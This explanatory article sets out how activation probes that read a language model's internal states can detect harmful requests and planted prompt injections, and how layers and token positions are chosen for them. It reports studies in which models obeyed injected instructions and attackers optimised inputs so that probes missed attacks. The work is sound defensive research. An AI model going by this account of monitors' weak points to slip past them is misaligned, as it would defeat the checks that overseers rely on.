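# Choosing the layers and token positions where activation monitors can catch harmful input

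## How input content moves through a model, and what an activation monitor can read

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model processes its input, and flags states that resemble those produced by harmful input. AI companies use such monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page the model reads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explainer for general readers, describes how a model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then produces words again. The monitor reads these activations rather than the text itself.

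A model with 80 layers that reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) computes at least 80,000 such lists, and a monitor usually reads a small fraction of them. Its builder has to choose a layer and a token position, and the harmful content may not be represented there. Which choices can work depends on how content moves through the model.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Before a model runs, software splits the text into tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, so there is one vector for each token position (place in the input sequence). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each position and adds it to that position's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token. One run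 of the tokens through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and an attention part, which moves content between positions. Attention uses the current vector at each position to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at others. The better a key matches, the more of the value from that key's position is added at the query's position. In the sentence "How are bombs made at home", the query at "made" might match the key at "bombs" well, and attention would then add some of the content at "bombs" to the vector at "made".

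In these models, each token position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A rule called the causal mask enforces this by setting the weight between a position's query and every later key to zero. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask each position could copy that token from the position after it.

The mask also saves computation, because later tokens cannot alter earlier states and the model needs to compute each state only once. During prefill, when the model processes the whole input before generating its first output token, it stores the keys and values of every layer at every position. Each output token then adds one new position, and the model compares that position's queries with the stored keys. The model can therefore retrieve information about a harmful word from the word's original position while writing the fiftieth word of its answer, even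 if no other input position carries that information, so a monitor that reads only the end of the input can miss it.

### What a state can contain

Write h(l, t) for the residual-stream vector at position t after layer l, and h(0, t) for the starting vector of token t. Call each such vector a state. If F_l stands for everything layer l computes, attention and feed-forward network together, then the causal mask gives

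h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + F_l( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) ).

The right-hand side contains only states from the layer below, and only at positions up to t. The same holds for each of those states, down to layer 0, where each vector depends only on its own token. So the state at layer l and position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, and the model computes it only from states at layers below l.

Any probe that reads h(l, t) therefore cannot detect content from after position t, at any layer, however the model was trained. It can detect content from earlier positions only if attention has carried that content to position t by layer l, which depends on what the model has learned.

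Take the six-word question again, with one token per word, in a model with four layers. The harmful word stands at position 3.

| | 1 How | 2 are | 3 bombs | 4 made | 5 at | 6 home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | never | never | own token | possible | possible | possible |
| After layer 3 | never | never | own token | possible | possible | possible |
| After layer 2 | never | never | own token | possible | possible | possible |
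| After layer 1 | never | never | own token | possible | possible | possible |
| Before layer 1 | never | never | own token | no | no | no |

Only 16 of the 24 states that the four layers produce could contain the word. Even in column 3, the word can become harder to detect because later layers keep adding to the vector.

A monitor that reads only the state at the alarming word can detect that word, but not what the user wants done with it. "How are bombs made safe again" shares its first four tokens with the earlier question about building a bomb, so the two questions have identical states in columns 1 to 4 at every layer. No probe on those columns can tell them apart, however well it is trained. The states first differ at position 5.

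Position 6 can receive information from all earlier positions, but moving that information takes layers. Suppose the model combines "bombs", "made" and "at" into a single meaning at position 5, in layer 2. Attention can carry that meaning to position 6 in layer 3 at the earliest, because each move from one position to another takes a layer. A probe at position 6 after layer 1 could detect at most the separate words.

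Real models differ from the grid in some details. In many, some layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, so content from far back must either pass through intermediate tokens over several layers or reach later tokens at a layer without the window. In some models that accept images, a patch can attend to both earlier and later patches of the same image, but not to anything after the image.

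### Probes, thresholds and AUROC

The simplest tool for reading a state is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

z = w · h + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A developer fits the weights w and the offset b by running labelled harmful and harmless examples through the model, saving the state at the chosen layer and position for each, and adjusting w and b until p is close to the labels. Geometrically, w is a direction, and z measures how far the state lies along it. A linear probe can therefore detect content only where the model represents it along roughly one direction, so the content may still be present when the probe fails to detect it.

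A probe becomes a monitor when someone adds a threshold τ and an action for the system to take if p exceeds τ. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe monitors set up this way at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, with a pooling rule that combines the scores at many positions into one.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the states anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta whose states have 8,192 numbers. A linear probe on one state needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations, while the model uses roughly 140 billion for each token. Their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with around a millionth of the computation. In Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers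 via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write that running the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of inference, while a probe adds 0.1%. The 0.1% is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

Only whoever runs the model gets this saving, because a customer who reaches a closed model through an interface can't read its activations. The saving also shrinks if the monitor needs extra tokens. One of the Anthropic designs appends a question about whether the input is harmful and probes the model's state at the end of that question, with an assumed overhead of 3%.

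Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless inputs score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the numbers of caught attacks and false alarms do. With the threshold τ at 0.5, this probe would catch two of the three attacks and raise one false alarm.

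A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates needed in practice. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the rest (the best language-model monitor caught 55%). At those rates, a probe screening a million requests, a thousand of them harmful, would raise 430 true alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. This is why Cunningham and colleagues score their classifiers only at logarithmically spaced false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and why most designs use the probe as a first filter and send its alarms to a slower second check.

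### Readable, causally effective and discriminating states

A good probe score is not enough to show that the model "knows" the input is harmful and acts on that knowledge. Content is *readable* at a state if a probe can recover it there. A state is *causally effective* if replacing it changes what the model does. For a monitor's purposes, a state is *discriminating* if a probe on it can distinguish the harmful content from harmless material that resembles it.

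A probe can detect a planted instruction in a model's hidden states even when the model obeys it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or the output of a software tool. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models to predict whether the latest tool output contained such an instruction. On attacks, system prompts and applications absent from training, the probe at each model's best layer reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, keeping versions that got the agent to obey. The probes, without retraining, still scored 0.999 on one model and 0.992 on another.

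Showing that a state has a causal effect requires an intervention. Suppose a model refuses "How are bombs made at home" and answers "How are cakes made at home". Activation patching can copy the state at position 3 after layer 1 from the bomb run into the cake run. If the model now refuses, that state is causally effective. Copying the state at position 3 after layer 4 instead cannot change the reply, because no layer remains to carry that state to another position, and its only use is to predict token 4, which the user has already typed. A probe might still read "bombs" from it easily. In early experiments at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that probe quality stayed high up to the final layer.

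A probe can score well on the usual test without reliably discriminating injections from harmless content. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained injection probes on six open models using Dong and colleagues' method and got near-perfect scores on that test. They then showed each probe the same point in the same task without an injection. At the default threshold of 0.5, and in applications familiar from training, the probes flagged a median 80% of these clean cases. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack. The probes had learned, among other things, how far along the conversation was. But the activations did contain the information needed to reduce these errors. A probe trained with such harmless cases among its negatives flagged 17% of the clean cases and 11% of the formatted notices. Discrimination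 therefore depends on the training examples as much as on the layer and position.

A monitor strictly needs only readable content and a state that distinguishes harmful from harmless input. An alarm is just as useful when it comes from a by-product that the model never uses. For example, the final-layer state at position 3 would be a good place to detect the word "bombs".

Causal effect may still matter once attackers adapt. Kale and Vishwanath cite work by Bailey and colleagues on inputs optimised to make the hidden states look harmless. If the probe reads a by-product, an attacker can suppress it without weakening the attack, whereas disguising a state that the model needs to carry out the request should weaken the attack too. This argument is plausible but not established, and the rewriting attack that Dong and colleagues ran does not settle it, because the search was designed to fool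 the agent, not the probe. Even without adaptive attackers, a probe that detects planted instructions will fire on attacks the agent would have ignored, so an operator who wants to know which ones the agent is about to follow needs to probe a state closer to the decision.

### Who runs activation monitors in 2026

The three best-known Western AI developers all use activation monitors. At Google DeepMind, research by Kramár and colleagues on prompts seeking help with cyberattacks informed the probes now running on user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes in those experiments read activations from a layer in the middle of the model.

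In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of the three models in its GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers monitor the model's activations as it runs. If these suggest that harmful content is about to appear, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It also uses activation classifiers to sort conversations by topic, and passes those that touch on biological or cyber risk to a reasoning model to assess. The full layered system caught 94.8% of a deliberately hard set of biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the activation classifiers and does not specify a layer or token position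 in its description of the design. In every round of testing up to launch, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute found cyber jailbreaks that worked across many requests. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presented the safeguards for its next model, Astra, as building on this system.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more robust and far cheaper successor that relies partly on probes. Anthropic also runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath, who cite the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

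Anthropic also has a method of reading activations that produces sentences instead of a probe's score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, but each reading requires a language model to write text, while a probe adds almost no computation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motive is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos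 5.2), which leaves less information for a monitor that reads only written reasoning.

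## Tracing where content is held: probing, patching and attention knockout

Before placing a monitor, a developer needs to know which layers and token positions contain the harmful content and whether the model still uses it there. Researchers investigate this with probing, activation patching, and attention knockout, which blocks attention between two positions. These methods can give different results for the same model and input.

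### Probing every layer and position

A probing sweep takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts with and without the content, and label them.
2. Run each prompt once and save the states at every layer, at positions that play the same role in every prompt, such as the last token of the planted instruction or of the whole input. Token 17 is a different kind of word in each prompt, so fixed position numbers rarely work.
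3. Fit a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and position.
4. Compute each probe's AUROC on prompts whose content and wording were absent from training.

One probe for each combination of 32 layers and five positions makes 160 probes. The best-scoring probe will look somewhat better than it is because it was selected from so many, so the developer should score it again on fresh prompts.

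It is harder to rule out that the probe has learned something else. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether probes can tell from a model's internal states if a command is one the user wants carried out or text to summarise. "Calculate 24 plus 76" appeared after "Execute this request" in some prompts and after "Summarize this note" in others, with and without quotation marks. In the strictest test, quotation marks went with one role in training and the other in evaluation, so a probe that relied on them would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, two open models. A classifier given only seven surface features, including length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, and probes trained on shuffled labels also stayed at chance.

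Such baselines are necessary because a probe can learn a task that has nothing to do with what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) describes a test in which each word gets a random label. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so only the difference of 26 points is evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe is only weak evidence that the content is absent.

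A probe that beats its baselines shows that the content is present, but the model may not use it. The experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered linguistic properties from models that could not have used those properties for their task.

### Patching states between paired prompts

To find out whether the model uses a state, researchers change it and watch the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one state at a time to its original value. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 points.

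Noise turned out to be a delicate tool. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the type of corruption and the choice of metric can change the conclusions, and that some corruptions seem to push the model outside its normal range. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend two ordinary prompts instead. Adapted to input content, their procedure runs as follows:

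1. Write two prompts of equal token length that differ only in the content of interest, and check that the model gives a different, correct answer to each.
2. Run one of them, the donor, and save its states.
3. Run the other, the recipient, up to a chosen layer. Overwrite the states at the chosen positions with the donor's, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Record whether the recipient's answer changes to the donor's.
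5. Repeat for every layer and position, over many pairs.

In the notation used earlier, with M for the set of patched positions, D for the donor run and B for the recipient run:

h′(l, t) = h_D(l, t) if t is in M, and h_B(l, t) otherwise.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the patched run gives the donor's answer:

flip rate(l, M) = (pairs with the donor's answer after patching) / (all pairs).

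The restoration score measures partial movement. It compares the probability of the donor's answer in three runs:

R = (P_patched − P_recipient) / (P_donor − P_recipient).

Suppose the donor's answer has a probability of 0.02 in the recipient run, 0.92 in the donor run and 0.65 after the patch. The restoration score is then R = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70, and the answer has flipped. A patch that raised the probability only to 0.30 would score 0.31 and might not flip the answer. It's worth measuring both the restoration score and whether the answer flips. When Yu and colleagues patched the state before a tool choice in Qwen-2.5-7B, a patch at layer 16 moved the gap between the two tools' scores by 1.2 and flipped no decisions, while a patch at layer 18 moved it by 34 and flipped every decision.

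A full sweep over 32 layers and 40 positions needs 1,280 patched runs for a single pair. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest starting with coarse patches and refining them. Patching one state at a time can also miss effects. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), patching the attention output of layer 18 had no visible effect at any single position, but had a prominent effect when the patch covered all tokens.

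If patching flips the output, the donor's state is sufficient to change it. Testing whether the original state was necessary requires copying in the other direction. Suppose a long request mentions a bomb at positions 3 and 20, and either mention is enough to make the model refuse. Copying the harmful state at position 3 into a harmless run produces a refusal. Copying the harmless state at position 3 into the harmful run changes nothing, because position 20 still triggers the refusal, so someone who ran only this second test would wrongly dismiss position 3. If the refusal instead depended on two words together, copying either harmful state alone into the harmless run would not produce a refusal, but replacing either one in the harmful run would prevent it.

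Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Changing "bombs" to "cakes" alters the topic as well as the harm, so either could cause a flip. A developer who wants to trace harm needs several kinds of prompt pairs, including some that keep the topic fixed.

### Controls for patching

A patch can change an answer merely by damaging the computation. The standard check is to insert a random vector of the same length (norm) as the donor's state. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took runs in which a model obeyed an instruction planted in retrieved text, and overwrote the state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs that had resisted. The model stopped obeying in 43.3% of cases, but a norm-matched random vector had the same effect, so the result does not show that the average state carried resistance to the instruction.

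The patch may have failed because of its donor. The donor averaged over retrieved texts on 300 topics, which probably blurred whatever distinguishes resistance from obedience. In a separate pilot with 60 prompts, Wen and colleagues used a donor built from attacks addressed directly to the model, where the contrast was clearer. It stopped 95.5% of the obedient runs, compared with 6.8% to 15.9% for averages of the pilot's own resisting runs. A failed patch may therefore be better evidence about the donor than about the state it replaced.

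Another check is to patch the same number of tokens at a different position. If that works just as well, the effect isn't specific to the chosen position. In Yu and colleagues' tests on a smaller Qwen model, the matched patch at the last token moved the gap between the tools' scores by 25.5, while patches at other positions moved it by less than 0.18. The shifted position has to come after the point where the prompts diverge, because before that point the causal mask makes the two runs' states identical and the patch replaces a vector with itself. Such a patch is still useful for testing the software. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) checked that patching a layer with its own activations changed the output by exactly zero.

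Some patches succeed regardless of what the model has learned. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this for the case where two prompts differ at a few tokens and the experimenter replaces those tokens' keys and values at every layer with the ones from the donor run. All other positions start with the same vectors as in the donor run and read the same keys and values at each layer, so they end with the donor's states and answer, even in a model with random weights. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves the final block out of its patching results because patching the answer token there comes close to copying the output.

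### Cutting attention edges

Patching locates a state that matters, but not the route by which its content reaches the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to trace that route. The experimenter chooses a reading position i, the content positions j that it should no longer see, and a range of layers. In those layers, the experimenter adds minus infinity to the attention score of each blocked pair:

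a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + m(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k) + m(i, k)),

where s is the score from comparing query and key, a is the resulting attention weight, and m is minus infinity for blocked pairs and zero for the rest. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so position i receives nothing directly from the blocked positions. The other weights grow to fill the gap: if position i had given three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first would raise the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Part of any effect may come from this shift, so a knockout needs a control that blocks an equally long random span.

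Blocking attention at one layer is rarely enough, because the next layer can retrieve the same content. Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers of 48 at a time in GPT-2, and five of 28 in GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt at earlier layers reduced that probability by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation ("is owned by") evidently reaches the last position before information about the subject.

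Content can still reach a position indirectly when attention knockout blocks the direct path in every layer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave a model images followed by yes/no questions and blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers. Accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%, although blocking a random span of equal size lowered it by less than one point. The tokens after the question, such as the instruction to answer yes or no, had already attended to it. They acted as relay tokens, and the answer position read the question's content from them.

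In "How are bombs made at home", blocking attention from "home" to "bombs" would likewise leave "made" and "at" as possible relays. Busigin and Pinter (2026) observed relaying on a small scale in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, where they split words into as many as six tokens. The model assembled the word's meaning at the last token, and the middle tokens passed on content from the earlier ones. Punctuation may relay the content of whole sentences. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that content from a prompt's first sentence moves to its full stop within the first four layers.

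One remedy is to block the relays as well, but a broader knockout also disrupts more of the model's other processing. Abhinandan and colleagues found that their broader knockout gave less clean results and used it only as supporting evidence. Attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) can also compensate for one another. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components restored about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving only 30% of the original effect visible. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models that accept images, a fallback route can take over almost completely. A large drop after a knockout therefore shows that the model needs the route when nothing replaces it, but the model may normally use a route even if blocking it causes only a small drop.

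Khan and colleagues combined knockout with patching in a small model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. A marker token in front of each option collects the evidence for it. The researchers swapped the names so that the right name stood beside the wrong description. One version of the model followed the name in 67% of a sample of these cases. Blocking each marker from attending to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 (of 28) cut this to 16% and left accuracy on unswapped options at 90%. Patching the markers with their original states undid the swap only from layer 16, which is consistent with the knockout result. An earlier patch fails because the marker attends to the swapped name again in later layers.

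In versions that Khan and colleagues had trained to ignore names, blocking the descriptions brought name-following back to between 56% and 58%. The names could still affect the output, but the descriptions had been overriding them. The researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand, including that the network would read names in its first third. Nine of the 12 predictions they could score failed, which is a good reason to measure each model rather than guess.

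### When the instruction leaves its own tokens

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) used patching to follow a single instruction through three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their three small tasks were to look up a value in a list, name the person who wanted to go somewhere, and return the first or last letter of a word. A lookup prompt might list "glyph: sigma, fruit: orange" and then name the field to return. The paired prompts differ only in that field name, so changing "glyph" to "fruit" changes the answer from "sigma" to "orange".

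Patching the keyword's states flipped most answers from the earliest layers up to a certain depth and hardly any in later layers. To locate this drop, Pola and Balasubramanian fitted a step to each curve of flip rate by layer, with one average before the break and another after it, and called the layer at the break the onset. The onset's depth varied between tasks and models but stayed about the same when they chained two tasks together, such as looking up a value and then returning its first letter. The fit returns a break for any curve, even one that declines gradually, so the onset is best read together with the curve.

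In the 8B model, patches at the last token before the answer showed the opposite pattern. They did almost nothing before the onset and began to flip answers soon after it, though never as many as the early keyword patches did.

Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The experiment supports a narrower claim. After the onset, changing the keyword's own state no longer affects the answer, so any information from the keyword that the answer depends on has moved elsewhere. As a negative control, they patched tokens from the list shared by both prompts and got no flips at any layer. This adds little evidence because the list comes before the keyword, so the causal mask guarantees identical states there in both runs. Patching a random vector into the keyword position, or patching a token after the keyword,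 would have been more informative.

### The handoff to the last token

For prompts that differ in one keyword and have a one-token answer, the architecture already determines what happens at both ends of the network.

| | Patch at the keyword | Patch at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | donor's answer | no change |
| After the last layer | no change | donor's answer |

Replacing the keyword's vector before the first layer has the same effect as typing the other keyword. Replacing the last token's state after the last layer replaces the state from which the model predicts its answer. In any model that answers both prompts correctly, the keyword must therefore influence the last token somewhere between these two points. Experiments can show at what depth this happens, how abruptly, and which tokens the content passes through.

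By the same reasoning, the flip rate at the last token should be as high after the final layer as the rate at the keyword was at the start. Pola and Balasubramanian found a lower peak and attribute it to a weaker, more compressed signal, but that cannot explain a gap that remains after the final layer. Perhaps their sweep ended before the final output, or they patched a token other than the one that produces the answer. Either way, their results are more reliable on which layers show the last-token effect than on how large it is.

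Other experiments place the handoff at similar points. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model adds a number of days to a weekday. The number reaches the last token at layer 15, patches at the weekday token stop working after about layer 17, and the answer appears at the last token around layer 18. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports the same handoff in small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, from a decisive token in the reasoning to the tokens just before the final answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions that forbid a word and found that patches at one position had no effect through layer 17. Its explanation is that the last token's early states matter little because later layers can still retrieve the necessary information.

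The components that recall facts differ more between models. Meng and colleagues, and later Geva and colleagues, attributed recall at the subject's last token to feed-forward networks. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more at that position in Qwen-based models.

In layers after the handoff, a monitor may still detect a harmful word at that word's position, but the activations there no longer affect the model's output.

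Most of this evidence comes from short prompts with one decisive word and a one-token answer. Pola and Balasubramanian also left out written reasoning and questions that need outside knowledge. The onset they measured applies only to the first output token, since later ones can attend to the keyword again. For instance, a model might use the last input token to determine whether to refuse, then attend to the request again for the details of its answer. Wen and colleagues, who found that the decision to obey an attack was easiest to change late in the network, report that patching a single token is much less effective in reasoning models and in agents that act over several steps.

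## Choosing the layer for text input

A monitor at the last input token needs a layer deep enough for attention to have carried the harmful content there. Whether even deeper layers work better has to be tested. The most direct evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who used probes and patching on the same models to find where a planted instruction can be read and where the model's state determines whether the model obeys it.

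### Where patching changes whether a model obeys

Wen and colleagues told five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to act as customer-service assistants for a fictional company and to decline unrelated requests. They sent 300 queries: direct attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions, stealthier attacks that hid the demand in a story or role-play, and harmless questions as controls. The researchers labelled replies as obedient or resistant by keyword matching and had another language model check the labels. Qwen3-4B, the 36-layer model they studied most closely, obeyed 28% of the attacks.

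At each layer, they patched the last prompt token of the obedient runs with the average resistant state, as in their test on retrieved text. The flip rate here is the share of obedient runs that became resistant.

A probe distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. But patching had little effect in Qwen3-4B through layer 18, after which the flip rate rose steeply to a peak of 91.7% at layer 24. In all five models, patching had no meaningful effect before 44% of the model's depth. Flip rates peaked at 77% to 92%, between 63% and 91% of depth.

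Obeyed and resisted attacks differ in wording, so the average state might have reflected differences in their content. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues used prompts that Qwen3-4B obeyed in some sampled replies and resisted in others. Patching layer 24 with the average resistant state raised the share of resistant replies from 57% to 93%. The average obedient state barely changed it (54%), and a random vector of the same size lowered it to 15%.

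The size of the effect depends heavily on the attacks. On more varied attacks from two public collections, the flip rate still peaked at layer 24, but at only 12%, compared with 1% for a random vector.

It would be natural to conclude that layer 24 is where the model decides, but a further experiment counts against this. A layer's output is the sum of three parts:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t),

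where a is the update from the layer's attention part and m the update from its feed-forward network. Replacing the whole sum at layer 24 flipped 90.5% of the obedient runs. Replacing only a flipped 21.4%, and so did replacing only m. If layer 24 had computed the decision, one of these updates should have accounted for most of the effect. Most of what mattered was already in h(23, t), which earlier layers had built up gradually. Layer 24 is therefore a point of leverage, where a single edit changes the outcome, and not the place of computation.

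After an early patch, later layers can still retrieve information about the attack from the attack's own tokens, as in the handoff experiments. The weak effect of early patches therefore doesn't show that the early states at the last token lack this information.

### Whether the layer with most leverage detects best

Wen and colleagues predicted that the layer with the most leverage would also be the best one to monitor. They trained linear classifiers on the states at the last prompt token, after compressing each state from 2,560 numbers to 128. They tested the classifiers on 100 harmless queries written with vocabulary typical of attacks, and on attacks disguised in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The experiment on layer 24's components also covered other layers, and the table lists its flip rates beside the detection results.

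| Layer of Qwen3-4B | Flip rate | AUROC | Recall on leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.888 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 0.993 | 100% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 0.892 | 100% |

The layer 1 result shows that a probe can read content related to harm without fully separating attacks from similar harmless questions. A layer 1 probe had an AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary harmless questions, but 0.888 against harmless questions that resembled attacks. After one layer, the last token can have collected little more than separate words, which probably explains why respelling them defeats the probe. The layer 24 probe also caught every attack in four other disguises, including synonyms and base64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

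This fits the prediction but only weakly supports it, because Wen and colleagues report detection scores for only three layers, including the first and the last. Most middle layers might beat those two, whether or not patching them has much effect. Scores for layers 8, 12 and 16, where patching does little, would have tested the prediction properly.

The flip rates don't track detection even across these three layers. Patching layer 36 flips almost as many replies as patching layer 24, yet the layer 36 probe ranks attacks hardly better than the layer 1 probe. Results from Wen and colleagues partly explain this. On two further public datasets, a random vector flipped exactly as many replies at layer 36 as the resistant average did, so the high flip rate there probably reflects general disruption. If leverage means the difference between the resistant average's flip rate and a random vector's,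 it does peak at layer 24 and disappear at layer 36. But the layer 36 probe still caught every leetspeak attack, so robustness to respelling seems to come with depth, regardless of leverage.

The probe also detected something different from what the patches changed. Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as encoding the decision to obey, but the model resisted 72% of these attacks. A probe that detected only that decision would score resisted attacks like harmless questions. Even if it recognised every obeyed attack, its AUROC would be about 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64. The actual AUROC was 0.993, so the probe detected the presence of an attack, or something that accompanies attacks in this dataset, which is still useful for a monitor.

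In some settings, patching gives a developer no clear layer to choose. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before answering, the flip rate peaked at 21%, at layer 31. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for a random vector. In simulated agent tasks, patching did no better than the random vector at any layer, although a probe could distinguish poisoned tool outputs from clean ones starting at the first layer. Most of the data was synthetic, in English and limited to a single exchange.

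Finally, an attacker who optimised against the layer 24 probe made it miss a large share of attacks while the model went on obeying. This weakens the case that an attacker can't disguise the internal state that makes the model obey without spoiling the attack. It doesn't refute the idea, because the probe may have relied on parts of the state that don't affect whether the model obeys.

These results don't justify using a patching sweep to choose a monitor's layer, though a sweep is useful for understanding a model. The results do support avoiding the first and last layers, but comparing probes directly would show that with less work.

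### How deep other detectors read

In other experiments, layers well before the final third worked well. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested detectors on prompt injections, including dormant ones that wait for a trigger. After retraining, a linear probe at layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (41% of depth) reached an AUROC of 0.9996 on held-out examples. It falsely flagged 0.3% of harmless Wikipedia material, compared with 39% and 47% for two text classifiers retrained for the same task. The test examples came from the same collection as the training data, so the score may not carry over to new attacks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that the best layer lies in the final third.

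The probe design comes from *PIShield* (2025), which compared layers for injection detection and also found that the final layer wasn't the best. The suggested reason is that the final layer's states are highly specialised for predicting the next token. The early Anthropic experiments showed that performance doesn't always drop at the final layer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the same design to two other models and used validation data to choose the layer, selecting layer 24 for a Qwen model and layer 20 for a Gemma model.

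A probe placed at too early a layer may detect topic or style instead of harm, and an ordinary test can miss this. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed probes at layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna-7B, an older open model with 32 layers. The layer 16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. The layer 8 probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at recognising harm, so it was probably detecting topic or style. However, the layer 16 probe blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimised against it.

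Probe accuracy can differ little between layers on familiar data. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), residual-stream probes for various kinds of harm had an accuracy of at least 0.84 at every layer except layer 1. Ranking the layers by accuracy on unfamiliar data more clearly favored layers 9, 11, 12, 14 and 15. These layers are close together, as one would expect when each layer changes the residual stream only slightly.

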